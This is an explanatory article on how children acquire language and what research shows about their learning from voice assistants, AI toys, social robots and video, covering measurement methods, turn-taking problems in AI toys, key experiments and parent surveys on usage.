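# Children's interaction with AI and its effect on language acquisition

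## How children learn to talk, and how the machines they talk to work

Language acquisition is the process by which children learn to understand and speak the language or languages around them. Until recently, only other people answered children when they spoke. Children now also talk to voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, chatbots such as ChatGPT, AI toys and social robots. AI toys hold open-ended conversations, usually by sending the child's speech over the internet to a language model. Social robots have a body and interact through speech, gaze and gesture. Researchers call all of these conversational agents. Many children encounter them while still learning to speak, and researchers study how this affects their vocabulary, understanding of stories, pronunciation and conversation. The research covers children from roughly birth to age twelve, with most of the evidence on ages three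 to eight, and includes both first and second languages.

### From first sounds to stories

Learning starts before birth. Newborns already prefer their mother's voice, according to the review *Developmental pathways to autism* (2014). Over the first year, a baby's hearing narrows towards the sounds of the native language. Infants in Japanese-speaking homes, for instance, lose the ability to tell some English vowels apart between 8 and 10 months. Babies first coo at about three months, according to *Canonical Babbling* (2019). Later they produce well-formed syllables such as "ba", which develop into their first words, usually around the first birthday.

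Children's understanding of words develops well ahead of their speech. Babies recognise a few very familiar words at 6 to 9 months, and by 16 months typically developing children understand between 92 and 321. Variation this wide makes it hard to draw conclusions from a study of only a handful of children.

In the second year, children's spoken vocabulary grows slowly at first and then quickly. They start to put two words together at around 18 to 20 months, according to *Language and communication skills in multilingual children on the autism spectrum* (2023). *Speech and Language Developmental Milestones*, a checklist from NIDCD, the US government's institute for hearing and speech research, gives "more cookie" as an example. According to the checklist, three-year-olds use sentences of four or more words, and four-year-olds use adult grammar, tell stories that stay on topic, and say most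 sounds correctly apart from a few late ones such as r, s and th. McLeod and Crowe (2018) found a similar pattern for consonants beyond English in *Children's consonant acquisition in 27 languages*, with five-year-olds having acquired most of the consonants of the language they hear. By five, a child should also be able to tell a story with at least two events and hold a conversation of more than three back-and-forth exchanges, according to *CDC Developmental Milestones*, the State of New Jersey's adaptation of the US public health agency's list. From then until about eight, children master the last consonants, tell longer and better connected stories, and begin to learn new words from reading as well.

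Children are slow to develop conversational timing. Adults typically answer a yes/no question in about 200 milliseconds, so quickly that they must plan the answer while the other person is still talking. Clark and Lindsey (2015), in *Turn-taking*, note that one- and two-year-olds take much longer and speed up only gradually, partly because they keep learning to answer new kinds of question. For preschool children, *Evolutionary Background of Precise Vocal–Respiratory Temporal Coordination in Human Infants* (2026) gives average delays of 0.8 to 1.8 seconds. A patient adult hardly notices these delays, but a machine that listens for silence will detect them.

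### How researchers measure a child's language

A claim that a toy "improves language" can mean several things, depending on the test. Receptive vocabulary is the words a child understands, and researchers usually measure it with pictures. In the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test, the standard test, the tester says a word and the child points to one of four pictures. A child who knows none of the words will get 25% right on average by pointing at random, so a score of 5 out of 20 is not evidence that the child knows any of them. Guessing is a bigger problem on very short tests. On a four-word test, a child who only guesses will get two or more right about 26% of the time.

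Expressive vocabulary is the words a child can produce. To measure it, a tester shows the child a picture and asks what it is. Guessing hardly helps, but the test can underestimate what children know, since many understand a word for weeks before they say it.

When toddlers are too young to sit a test, researchers ask their parents which words they know. *Wordbank* (Frank, Braginsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the MacArthur-Bates inventories, checklists on which parents mark those words, as an easy and inexpensive way to gather data. The obvious weakness is that the results depend on the parent's judgment. A parent who knows that a child has spent a month with a word-teaching robot may well tick more generously.

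Day-long recordings avoid that problem. The most common system is LENA, which *From data to discovery* (2025) describes in detail. The child wears a small recorder in a chest pocket, and software sorts the sound into adult women, adult men, the child wearing the device, other children, noise, television and silence. The software uses the acoustics of speech and does not need to recognize words. Brushe, Mittinty and colleagues (2025), in *The Causal Effect of Parent–Child Interactions on Child Language Development*, used LENA to count conversational turns over a 16-hour day. The software defines these turns as alternations between adult and child within five seconds of each other. It has no category for talking toys, so researchers need another way to measure how much of a child's conversation is with a machine.

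Tests also differ in what they cover. A standardised test samples language in general and has been tried on a large group of children, so its scores have meaning outside the study. The one Brushe and colleagues used covers sentence structure, word structure and expressive vocabulary, and has an average score of 100. A researcher-made test covers only what the study taught. Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ELLA*, built a storytelling robot for four- to six-year-olds and tested each child on the four words the child's parents had chosen for the robot to teach, using pictures the researchers generated with an AI model. This is a sensible way to check whether children learned the words they were taught, but it cannot show whether their language improved overall.

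To compare results across tests, researchers convert them into effect sizes in standard deviations (SD), often written *d*:

*d* = (average of the group with the treatment − average of the group without it) ÷ SD of the scores

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around the average. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the SD, so a 3-point difference on a test with an SD of 15 is an effect of 0.2. If *d* is 0.5, the average child in the treated group scores higher than about 69% of the untreated group. The same effect size can represent different amounts of learning on different tests. If children taught ten words learn three, children in the comparison group learn one, and the SD is two words, the effect is 1.0, which looks very large although the difference is only two words.

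### What helps

According to NIDCD, language develops best where a child consistently hears other people speak. The quality of that speech matters as well as the quantity. For example, a father at the stove could just say "Careful" to his daughter. If he says "Careful, the pan's still hot from the oven", and answers when she asks "Why hot?", she hears a reason, a new word or two and an answer to her own question, as well as the warning.

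A two-year-old says "Truck!", her mother says "A big truck. Where's it going?", and the child says "Home." Each reply is contingent, meaning that it comes promptly and depends on what the other person just said. Turn counts are meant to capture this back-and-forth. Brushe and colleagues followed 296 Australian children, recording a day at home every six months from the age of 6 months to 4 years. They weighted the data so that children with many and few turns were similar in factors such as the mother's education, books in the home and screen time. They then estimated how the children would have scored at age four with different amounts of conversation. The estimated score was 97.2 if every child had stayed at the 5th percentile for turns, 102.2 at the median and 111.4 at the 95th percentile.

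Brushe and colleagues call these effects small. Going from the bottom to the middle, which at age four means going from 126 turns a day to 704, corresponds to a difference of about a third of an SD. Going from the bottom to the top corresponds to nearly a full SD, but few families could increase their turns that much. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because the children's language was first tested at age three, and early talkers may have drawn more conversation out of their parents.

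Joint attention means that two people attend to the same thing and each knows that the other does. For example, a baby points at a cat and looks back at his grandmother, who follows his finger and says, "Cat! The cat's asleep." He hears the word while looking at the cat, which removes much of the guesswork about what it means.

A recast repeats a child's incorrect sentence in correct form without pointing out the mistake. If a child says "He goed home," the adult might reply "Yes, he went home, didn't he?" The child hears the right form just after the wrong one, and the conversation carries on. The effect of recasts is hard to isolate because programmes tend to teach them together with other habits. In *The Effects of a Parent-Implemented Language Intervention on Late-Talkers' Expressive Skills* (2021), trained parents responded more to what their children said, expanded on it more, and talked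 more over picture books instead of just reading them out. The change in how they shared books was associated with children using more words and a wider variety of words, but this doesn't show how much recasts alone help.

Dialogic reading, in which an adult reads a story aloud, asks the child questions and builds on the answers, has the best quantitative results. The adult stops at a picture and asks "Why is the bear hiding?", the child says "Scared", and the adult says "He's scared of the thunder. What do you do when there's thunder?" *Efficacy of a dialogic book-sharing intervention in a South African birth cohort* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that pooled 16 studies with 626 parent-child pairs and found gains of 0.59 standard deviations in expressive vocabulary (the words children say) and 0.22 in receptive vocabulary (the words they understand). The larger gain in expressive vocabulary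 makes sense, since the questions make children practise speaking. *Interactive Elaborative Storytelling* (2019) notes that children at risk of language difficulties gained less than their peers, possibly because questions that call for inference are too hard for a child with little language.

To help a child learn to talk, a conversation partner has to hear what she said, wait while she finds the words, know what she is looking at, and respond to what she meant.

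### One sentence through an AI toy

Suppose a four-year-old holds up a stuffed rabbit and tells an AI toy "Bunny wants to go ... in the boat", pausing for a second and a half to think.

The toy's software first has to detect whether the child has finished speaking. It uses voice activity detection, which marks each moment of audio as speech or not speech. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes the usual rule, which is that the system treats the turn as over and prepares a reply after a set period of silence. If that period is one second, the toy may treat "Bunny wants to go" as the whole sentence and start answering just as the child mentions the boat. Figueiredo (2025), in *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids*, notes that young children using voice-only agents often pause mid-utterance, which is natural in child speech, and that these pauses often trigger premature or wrong replies.

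Making the toy wait longer would reduce interruptions, but it would also delay the toy's reply after every finished sentence. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) measures this trade-off using recordings of Turkish speech, not of children. Half of the pauses within a turn lasted less than half a second, but some were much longer. A system with a fixed timeout had to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn to avoid interrupting more than one pause in ten. Children's long pauses presumably make the trade-off worse.

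A better approach is to analyze the words as well. "Because the" is unfinished, however long the silence after it. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) combines a model that analyzes the words with one that analyzes the voice. In ideal conditions, the robot can wait through a 3-second pause and still reply within half a second when the speaker has finished. In the Turkish recordings, though, scoring the text cut the delay by less than a tenth of a second. A detector that analyzed only the words would also fail on the rabbit sentence, because "Bunny wants to go" is already a complete sentence.

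The ELLA robot uses both silence and sentence completeness to decide when a child has finished speaking. It waits up to 10 seconds for the child to begin, then ends the turn after 1.5 seconds of silence, or after an extra half-second if a separate detector classifies the sentence as complete. It still cut children off. One six-year-old describing a roller coaster had just said "because it was so fun and" when the robot interrupted to define the word "adventure".

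Once the turn is over, speech recognition turns the recording into text, with more mistakes for young children than for adults. Often only this text is passed on, without the child's tone of voice or anything the child can see, such as the rabbit. In another ELLA session, a girl begged the robot to wait while she ran to fetch her toy axolotl, the same animal as in the story. The robot carried on with its question about "gumption", and when she came back and held up the toy, it started to explain what the word means. An adult would have looked at the axolotl, but the robot was working from a transcript, so joint attention failed when the child was trying hardest to establish it.

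The text then goes to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to compose new replies piece by piece. *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) presents ToyTalk, a system built for children to design their own talking toys. Along with the child's latest words, its model receives a written description of the toy's character and the conversation so far. Some systems also check replies for safety. ELLA passes each reply through a second model that looks for unsafe content, and generates a new reply if any is found.

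Last, a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. Each stage adds to the child's wait. ELLA's first prototype took about 10 seconds to respond, and children talked over it or lost interest. Antony and colleagues shortened the wait partly by changing how the robot detects the end of a turn and partly by having it start speaking as soon as the first chunk of audio was ready. Even with adults, no voice agent tested in *EVA-Bench* (2026) can yet match the 200-millisecond gap of human conversation, so the benchmark sets loose timing limits.

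Conversation can also break down while the toy is talking. *Everything Counts* notes that in a purely silence-based system, any audible speech can make the agent stop mid-sentence, even an "uh huh" that only meant "go on". By contrast, when researchers filmed 14 young children playing with a soft toy called Gabbo, the toy sometimes kept talking when they interrupted and mistook parents' voices for the child's, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* (2026).

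### Scripts, language models, robots and hidden people

Most studies from before 2023 used scripted agents, which choose from replies written in advance. Mattel's Hello Barbie doll, for example, used speech recognition to pick from more than 8,000 recorded lines. Scripts are useful in experiments because every child hears the same questions and the researcher can check each line beforehand. But a script fails when a child says something its writers did not foresee. An LLM agent can follow the child to an unexpected topic, but its replies differ from child to child and are sometimes wrong.

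Whether an agent has a body is separate from what controls it. A social robot may run on a script or on an LLM. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls the machine instead, while the child believes that it acts by itself.

These differences affect what we can conclude from a study. If a child answers the question about the hiding bear after three seconds with an indistinct "Cause the thunder," a hidden person waits, understands her and builds on the answer. A scripted agent may only be able to reply "Good thinking!", whatever she said. An LLM agent might do as well as the person if it did not treat her silence as the end of her turn and its speech recogniser caught "thunder". A good result from a Wizard of Oz study therefore shows what responsive conversation can do when every stage works, which is not guaranteed in a toy that a family buys. Similarly, a disappointing result from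 a scripted speaker does not show how well an LLM agent would do. Antony and colleagues say that much of the earlier work on robots for children's language relied on scripts or hidden operators, so these limits apply to a large part of the literature.

An LLM inside a toy does not guarantee open conversation. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children use three commercial toys built on language models. When one girl asked her toy to continue a story, it either stayed silent or gave a stock line, "What would you like to do today?", as a scripted toy might. Language gains from robots may also come from their gaze and gestures, which a plush toy with only a loudspeaker lacks.

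## What theory and experiments with live speakers and video predict

When a girl points at a digger and her father says "That's a digger", she gets a contingent reply (one that responds to what she just did) from a person who shares her attention. Machines can now give a version of this reply. Whether they can teach a small child language depends partly on whether the reply or the person matters more. Psychologists were testing this with live speakers, television and video calls well before AI toys were sold.

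### Replies or shared attention

According to the contingency account, prompt and relevant replies are what help children learn from a speaker. Babies notice contingency early, even when it comes from something that isn't a person. *Infants' understanding of the epistemic nature of eye gaze* (Demke-Pettigrew, 2008) describes a 1998 experiment in which Johnson, Slaughter and Carey showed 12- to 15-month-olds a fuzzy, shapeless object. The babies followed its "gaze" if it had something like a face or had responded to them. When both were true, they followed its gaze at least as readily as an unfamiliar adult's. Deligianni (2011) cites similar results at 10 and 12 months with a robot and a faceless puppet.

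According to the social-partner account, children learn words because they take the speaker to be someone who shares their attention and intends to tell them something. Nautilus' *When Kids Talk to Machines* (2024) describes the classic evidence, an experiment Dare Baldwin published in 1991. A toddler of 16 to 19 months played with one toy while another object was hidden in a bucket. An adult looked into the bucket and said "It's a modi!" Toddlers typically checked where the adult was looking, and later picked the object from the bucket as the modi. They would have picked the toy in their hands if they simply linked words to whatever they were looking at. Children are also reluctant to attach a word to anything when they hear it from a loudspeaker and can't see who is speaking.

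These accounts overlap. Beier and Carey (2013) treat a contingent response as one of the signs infants use to decide what counts as an agent, so replying may be what makes something seem like a partner. The accounts can be told apart only if a child can find a machine responsive without thinking that it pays attention or has intentions.

Sociocultural theory, a broader tradition, describes children as apprentices who learn by taking part in activities with more skilled members of their community. *A Perspective on Building Ethical Datasets for Children's Conversational Agents* (Bailey, Patel and Gurari, 2021) applies the theory to Alexa and Siri. It argues that these agents can act as social peers from whom children learn, because they listen, pause and respond. But the theory doesn't settle the disputed question of whether a toddler will accept a machine as a member of the community.

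### Mandarin from people and from DVDs

At nine months, babies are already losing the ability to tell foreign speech sounds apart. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tested whether about five hours of Mandarin could reverse the loss. They randomly assigned 32 American babies, averaging 9.3 months old, to hear either Mandarin or English in 12 sessions over four weeks. Native speakers read children's books and played with toys in front of one to three babies at a time, making eye contact and using the babies' names.

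Afterwards each baby heard one Mandarin consonant over and over. If the baby turned when the consonant changed, a mechanical toy, such as a bear pounding a drum, lit up. Babies also earned credit for not turning when the consonant stayed the same, so a baby who turned at random would score about 50%. The 10 babies who completed the Mandarin sessions and the test scored 65.7%, and the 11 in the English group scored 56.7%. The gap is just under three trials out of 30, but it amounts to about 1.2 standard deviations because scores varied little within each group. The Mandarin group did as well as babies of similar age in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

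Kuhl and colleagues then played another 32 babies studio-quality DVDs of the same speakers, books and toys. Half the babies got picture and sound, and half got sound only. Each heard about 50,000 syllables of Mandarin, compared with 33,000 in the live group. But they showed no learning, and their scores did not differ from those of the babies who had heard only English.

In the University of Washington's announcement, Kuhl said that babies can pick up such sounds "but only if the language is produced by a human". The voices on the DVDs were also human, but the babies who watched them had no speaker in the room. Unlike a recording, a speaker in the room can, for example, use the baby's name, wait until he looks back, and hold up a solid toy. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

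Attention may partly explain the difference between live and recorded speech. On a five-point scale, observers rated the babies' attention at about 3.5 in the live sessions, 2.8 for the DVDs and 1.5 for sound only. But the babies who watched DVDs paid far more attention than those who heard only the sound, yet learned no more, so attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The comparison between live and recorded speech is also weaker than it looks, because Kuhl and colleagues assigned babies at random within each experiment but not between the two, and 11 of the 32 babies dropped out of the live experiment, against 4 of 32 for the recordings.

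Kuhl and colleagues suggested that a live person holds babies' attention and that her gaze shows them what she is talking about. The songbird studies they cite have mixed results. White-crowned sparrows reject another species' song when they hear it on tape, but learn it from a live bird. Yet young birds that can press a key to play a recording do learn from it, so some control over the sound can replace live company for them. Kuhl named her view in a later paper, *Is speech learning 'gated' by the social brain?* She proposes that social interaction opens a gate to learning speech.

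If there is such a gate, it may be specific to speech. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes two cases in which recordings restored a fading ability. Babies of 8 to 10 months regained sensitivity to faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and 12-month-olds regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms from a CD played at home while their parents went about their routine.

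### The video deficit

Toddlers learn less from a screen than from a person in many tasks, not just in language. Psychologists call this the video deficit. *Do semantic contextual cues facilitate transfer learning from video in toddlers?* (Zimmermann, Moser and colleagues, 2015) tested 165 children aged about 2 or 2½. An experimenter, either in the room or on video, showed some of them three times how to slide magnetic pieces together to make a fish or a boat. The scripted comments were the same in person and on video, but the children who watched the video copied the actions significantly less well. *Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018) summarises two earlier experiments in which two-year-olds had to find a hidden object by following spoken directions. They did so about three times as often when the speaker was in the room as when she was on television.

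Several explanations for why toddlers learn less from video than from live speakers don't involve conversation: objects look different on a screen, toddlers have trouble treating a picture as information about the real world, and their memories don't transfer easily from one setting to another. A talking toy rabbit is a solid object in the child's own room, so these problems should not much affect learning from it. They could still affect learning from a chatbot with an animated face on a tablet.

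Another explanation is that toddlers have learned not to expect people on screens to respond to them. In several studies that Troseth and colleagues cite, infants who first saw an unresponsive person on video then reacted less when someone tried to engage them over a live link. A child might likewise stop listening to a toy that keeps interrupting or ignoring her, even when it gets things right.

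The deficit shrinks with age. Preschoolers' vocabulary grew after they watched *Sesame Street*, for example, although the programme could not respond to them. Results from four-year-olds may therefore not hold for two-year-olds, or vice versa.

### Putting the replies back

A video call has the flat picture of television, but the speaker can respond to the child. In *Skype Me!* (2014), Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff used video calls to separate the effect of the flat picture from the effect of the speaker's responses. According to *Responsive Interactions Key to Toddlers’ Ability to Learn Language* (2013), an announcement from SRCD, the society that publishes the journal in which the study appeared, the researchers randomly assigned 36 two-year-olds to learn new verbs from a person in the room, from a person on a video call, or from a recording of the same person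 teaching another child.

According to *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens*, the children were 24 to 30 months old and heard four invented verbs, such as "meeping" for a turning action. In the live and video-call groups, the experimenter first played with each child and called them by name. She then performed the actions while saying things like "I'm meeping this toy". In the test, each child saw two clips side by side, only one of which showed the action the verb named, and heard "Where is meeping?" The researchers recorded where the child looked.

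Children learned the verbs from the live person and the video call, and could recognise the actions when someone else performed them. They did not learn from the recording. *Blicking through video chats* (Roseberry, 2011), an earlier dissertation on the same question, reports that the video-call group learned as much as the live group. How much children looked at the speaker's eyes during responsive teaching also predicted how much they learned.

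This is the best evidence that replies matter in addition to the picture, but it is weaker evidence that a video call is as good as a visit. With about 12 children per group, a study would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about four times in five. The recording was also a flawed comparison because the woman on it was visibly responding to somebody else, which may be more confusing than no response at all. Because the partner on the video call was a person, both the contingency account and the social-partner account can explain why children learned from her.

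Troseth and colleagues ran the larger and stricter experiment. They used a version of Baldwin's bucket to teach one word to 176 toddlers, half about 24 months old and half about 30 months. The speaker was either in the room or on a screen, and either responsive or unresponsive. Each of these four conditions had 22 children of each age. A responsive speaker used the child's name and paused if the child got distracted. An unresponsive speaker smiled and talked on a fixed schedule whatever the child did. Children then chose between two real objects four times, so guessing would give an average of 2 correct choices.

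| Speaker | Average at 24 months (out of 4) | Average at 30 months (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64 | 3.09 |
| In the room, unresponsive | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| On screen, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On screen, unresponsive | 2.18 | 2.00 |

Only three of these averages are reliably above chance: those for both age groups with a responsive speaker in the room, and for the older children with an unresponsive speaker in the room. Responsive video did not reliably teach either age group. At 30 months, the speaker's presence in the room had a significant effect, but her responsiveness did not. At 24 months, neither factor had a significant effect.

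This result counts against the idea that contingency is all a toddler needs, but it does not show that video calls fail to teach. The 30-month-olds averaged 2.55, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 3.2, so they could have learned nothing or as much as children learned from the responsive live speaker. The task was also harder than Roseberry's. Children heard the word four times instead of 12, had no warm-up games over the video link, and had to recognise an object on a table after seeing it on a screen. Troseth and colleagues collected their data before video calls were common, so the children had no experience of someone on a screen responding to them. Two other studies found that toddlers were more likely to learn from a video call when an adult sat beside them and responded to the person on screen.

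The 30-month-olds learned a word from a live speaker who ignored their reactions, so by that age contingency is not necessary either. Troseth and colleagues suggest that older toddlers have had more practice in group settings such as daycare, where much of the talk they hear is not meant for them.

### What each account predicts for a machine

If contingent replies are what help children learn language, a child should learn about as much from a robot or toy that names things for her, answers when she speaks, and waits when she looks away as from a person who used the same words with the same timing. It should not matter much what she thinks the machine is. Improving its timing and speech recognition should bring it closer to a human teacher.

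If children learn because they see the speaker as a partner who pays attention and has intentions, they should learn less from a machine than from a person, even when the machine's replies are just as good. The gap should be widest in children under three, because a toddler with few words depends heavily on working out what the speaker is looking at and means. A five-year-old can learn from an explanation, such as "gumption means being brave and trying anyway", whether or not she believes the speaker has a mind.

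An experiment to distinguish the contingency account from the social-partner account would need a person and a machine, each in a responsive and an unresponsive version, with the same words, objects and number of repetitions. The results would support the contingency account if the responsive machine taught as well as the responsive person and clearly better than the unresponsive machine. They would support the social-partner account if the responsive machine taught no better than the unresponsive one while the responsive person succeeded. A result in between would mean that both matter. The groups would have to be much larger than usual. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64 children per group, and showing that two teachers are equally good takes more children than showing that one is better.

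In such a test, the human teacher would have to avoid things parents normally do, such as bringing up last week's trip to the farm, responding to boredom and changing their tone of voice. This would make the test of the mechanism fair, but the result would not show whether a toy teaches as well as a parent.

### The nearest tests so far

Demke-Pettigrew came closest, but used a robot instead of an AI system. In three experiments, 18-month-olds heard a human or a robot name unfamiliar objects in a version of Baldwin's task. The toddlers used the human's gaze to work out which object a new word referred to. They followed the robot's gaze too, but did not use it to learn what the word meant, even when the robot had first interacted with them contingently. In a separate experiment, 18-month-olds expected a person's behavior to depend on what she had been able to see, but did not expect this of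 a robot.

This favours the social-partner account at the age where it makes its boldest prediction. Demke-Pettigrew also suggests that infants' idea of what can have a mind has narrowed by 18 months. That would explain why younger babies follow the gaze of shapeless objects, and would mean that success with one-year-olds does not guarantee success with toddlers. But the experiments tested whether a child could use a robot's gaze to work out what a word meant. A machine that could see and name what the child was already looking at would not need the child to read its gaze. Toys that work only from a transcript of the child's speech cannot see what the child is looking at.

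In *Temporal Contingency Augments Attention to a Referent in a Word Learning Task* (2019), Tsuji, Mazuka and Swingley replaced the person with two faceless shapes on a screen, which they showed to 40 Japanese toddlers aged 14 to 17 months. Using an eye tracker, they made one shape jump and beep when the child looked at it and turn when the child looked away. The other shape made the same kinds of movement at times unrelated to the child's gaze. Each shape then turned towards an object while the toddlers heard the object's name.

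The toddlers followed both shapes' turns equally well but learned the name from neither. In the test, they looked more at the named object regardless of which word they heard. The wrong word drew their gaze to that object more strongly after the responsive shape than after the unresponsive one, so contingency affected their attention without teaching them the word. The experiment is a severe test, since the shapes had distorted voices and no faces, and the naming followed a set sequence instead of the child's gaze. Another 34 toddlers did not provide usable data.

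Studies with robots support the contingency account more when they measure something other than word learning. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 studies of robots with children aged 2 to 35 months. Toddlers who had interacted more with a robot beforehand were more likely to copy its actions, though they still copied people more. Two-year-olds stayed on topic longer when a toy robot repeated and expanded on what they had said than when it changed the subject. But 17-month-olds followed a person's gaze more often than a robot's.

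None of these studies fully tests an AI system that composes its own replies. Most of the robots in the review by Flatebø and colleagues performed pre-programmed actions, and few of the studies compared the robot with a human or anything else. The review's search ended in May 2023, so it would have missed any trials of the talking toys that came later. *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning*, a 2023 review, reports that faces on screen in infant experiments almost never adapt to what the baby does. The claim that a responsive AI will teach children under three to talk therefore rests mainly on experiments in which the responsive partner was a person.

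### Complement or substitute

Ying Xu, who designs and tests AI reading companions at Harvard, is among the more hopeful researchers. In *Different but complementary*, a 2024 Joan Ganz Cooney Center essay, she argues that well-designed AI can add to what children get from family, teachers and friends. In her experiments, young children learned from an AI that asked questions about a story, and in some settings they learned as much as they did from a person.

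Xu's argument holds even if contingency is only part of the explanation. She reports that children talk more with people than with AI, and are more likely to steer the conversation, add their own thoughts and ask follow-up questions. Xu calls these child-driven parts of a conversation "the active ingredient" in development, and says that AI still falls short in encouraging them. She also finds that children as young as four recognise that AI does not look, talk or act like a human. Two-year-olds may not make that distinction in the same way, so her results cannot be assumed to apply to them.

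Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff, who worked on the video-call experiment, are more cautious than its result might suggest. In the SRCD announcement, Hirsh-Pasek credited learning to "live, back-and-forth responsive interactions with caring adults", so her explanation includes the adult as well as the responsiveness. Golinkoff told Nautilus in 2024 that AI tools should only supplement human interaction. By August 2026, Hirsh-Pasek was discussing AI's spread to toddlers with Sweta Shah on Brookings' podcast *AI and toddlers* (2026).

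The Nautilus essay adds that small children have little basis for deciding whether to trust a chatbot. From about 18 months, children are selective about whom they believe when learning words. They are less willing to learn from someone who has just called an apple a dog, or who sounds unsure, but a chatbot can sound confident when it is wrong.

Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago who runs a cochlear implant programme for children, worries for a different reason. In NPR's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026), she argues that AI can open Kuhl's social gate in ways that earlier technology could not, making it both a promising tutor and a tempting substitute for people. If she is right, a talking bear may engage toddlers well enough to take their parents' place, whereas the social-partner account predicts that a toddler could chat with the bear for an hour and learn very few words.

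## What surveys, logs and observed play show about use

A child can learn words from a talking bear, or talk less with her parents because of it, only if she spends time talking to it. To find out how often this happens, researchers have surveyed parents, logged what children say to machines and filmed children at play. Their work shows roughly how many children talk to machines, what they say and where the conversations go wrong, but none of it measured whether the children's language grew.

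### How many children use voice assistants and chatbots

*Use of Voice Assistants and Generative AI by Children and Families* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,447 parents by the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, can't show how many American children use AI. Parents could take part only if they had a child who already used a voice assistant, and those with several such children had to answer for the one who used it most. Writers on children and AI still often cite the survey as the source for the claim that 87% of American children aged three to twelve have access to AI-powered devices.

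Figures for access can also overstate use. Bickham and colleagues asked about devices commonly used to reach a voice assistant, and found that 94% of the children owned or could use a smartphone, 92% a tablet and 88% a smart speaker. By this measure, a four-year-old who watches cartoons on her father's phone has access to an AI device, even if she has never used its voice assistant.

The survey is more useful for showing how often young users talk to their assistants. Its participants were chosen for being active users, but only 39% of the three- to five-year-olds had used an assistant on a smart speaker at least once a day over the previous 30 days. Another 46% had used one less often, and 15% had not used one at all. Among ten- to twelve-year-olds, 49% had used one at least once a day.

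A better source for children in general is the survey that McClain, Sidoti and colleagues (2025), in *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*, describe. In May 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, questioned 3,054 parents of children aged 12 and under. It recruited them by randomly sampling home addresses, and parents with several children answered about one picked at random. Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch* breaks the answers down by age:

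| Child's age | Ever uses a voice assistant | Ever uses an AI chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 12% | not asked |
| 2 to 4 | 27% | not asked |
| 5 to 7 | 36% | 3% |
| 8 to 10 | 46% | 7% |
| 11 to 12 | 53% | 15% |

Use rises steadily with age, so it is least common when children are learning the basics of speech. Only about a quarter of parents of two- to four-year-olds reported any use of a voice assistant, while 84% said that a child of this age watched YouTube.

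Even these figures probably overstate how much children talk to voice assistants. Pew asked whether the child "ever" used or interacted with one, "even if just to watch videos or listen to music", so a child who once asked for a song counts the same as one who talks to Alexa every morning. The chatbot figures could be too low, because they cover only what parents knew about, and some parents said they weren't sure or didn't know what a chatbot was. They are also a year and a half old, and use has probably grown since.

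Other surveys give much larger numbers, mostly because they define AI more broadly. In August 2024, Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that studies children and technology, surveyed 1,578 parents of children up to age eight. According to THE Journal's *Research* (2025), 29% said their child had used AI for school-related learning. Common Sense Media's press release, *Digital Childhood Starts at Age Two* (2025), gives the figure as one in three.

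Nine months later, only 3% of parents of five- to seven-year-olds surveyed by Pew said their child used chatbots. Children can't have given up AI that quickly, so the two surveys must have counted different things. A parent may well count a reading app that adjusts its difficulty as AI, though the child never talks to it. The 29% also combines age groups that differ in use. Supreet Mann, Common Sense Media's research director, told Axios (*Study zeroes in on AI's youngest users*, 2025) that the notable findings concerned five- to eight-year-olds, and that only a small percentage of under-fives had used AI.

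In the same survey, 55% of parents whose child had used AI thought it had made no difference to the child's understanding of school material, 23% thought the effect was mostly positive and 5% thought it was mostly negative. These are parents' impressions of schoolwork, and a parent might not notice if a child learned a few new words.

The highest recent figure comes from Common Sense Media (2026), which surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% used AI, nearly a quarter of them every day. Differences in date and age range explain part of the gap from Pew's 15% for 11- and 12-year-olds. Who answered also matters, because many parents don't know how their teenagers use AI, according to the full report (Common Sense Media, 2026). But much of this use involves no conversation. According to Screenagers, a documentary project about young people and screens, the same survey found that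 75% use the AI answers in search results. Reading these answers counts as using AI, but it gives children more practice in reading than in talking.

The headline figures also don't separate talk that could plausibly help a child's language from other talk. "Play the dinosaur song" is four words long and gets music in reply. "Why do dinosaurs have small arms?" is a full sentence and gets an explanation, perhaps with a new word in it. Telling a toy rabbit what happened at nursery takes several sentences in order, and the rabbit has to ask about them. All three count as use, but a family with a smart speaker may hear only the first.

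### AI toys in homes and shops

In December 2025 the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,004 US parents of children up to age eight for Common Sense Media. Robb and Mann (2026) report in *AI in the Toy Box* that 49% had bought an AI toy or device or were considering one. Parents were told not to count general voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, which makes the answers easier to interpret than those in most surveys.

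In a survey of parents reported by Klein (2026) in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, 15% had bought an AI toy and another 10% definitely planned to. The summary figure of "nearly half" is misleading because it also includes parents who had only thought about buying one. Ownership was 19% among parents of five- to eight-year-olds and 12% among parents of younger children. The survey ran from 1 to 8 December, so it missed many of that year's Christmas presents.

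Robb and Mann found that 78% of Black parents, 61% of Hispanic parents and 36% of White parents owned an AI toy or might buy one, and that lower-income households showed more interest in buying one. Any effect of these toys on children's language may therefore be concentrated in some communities.

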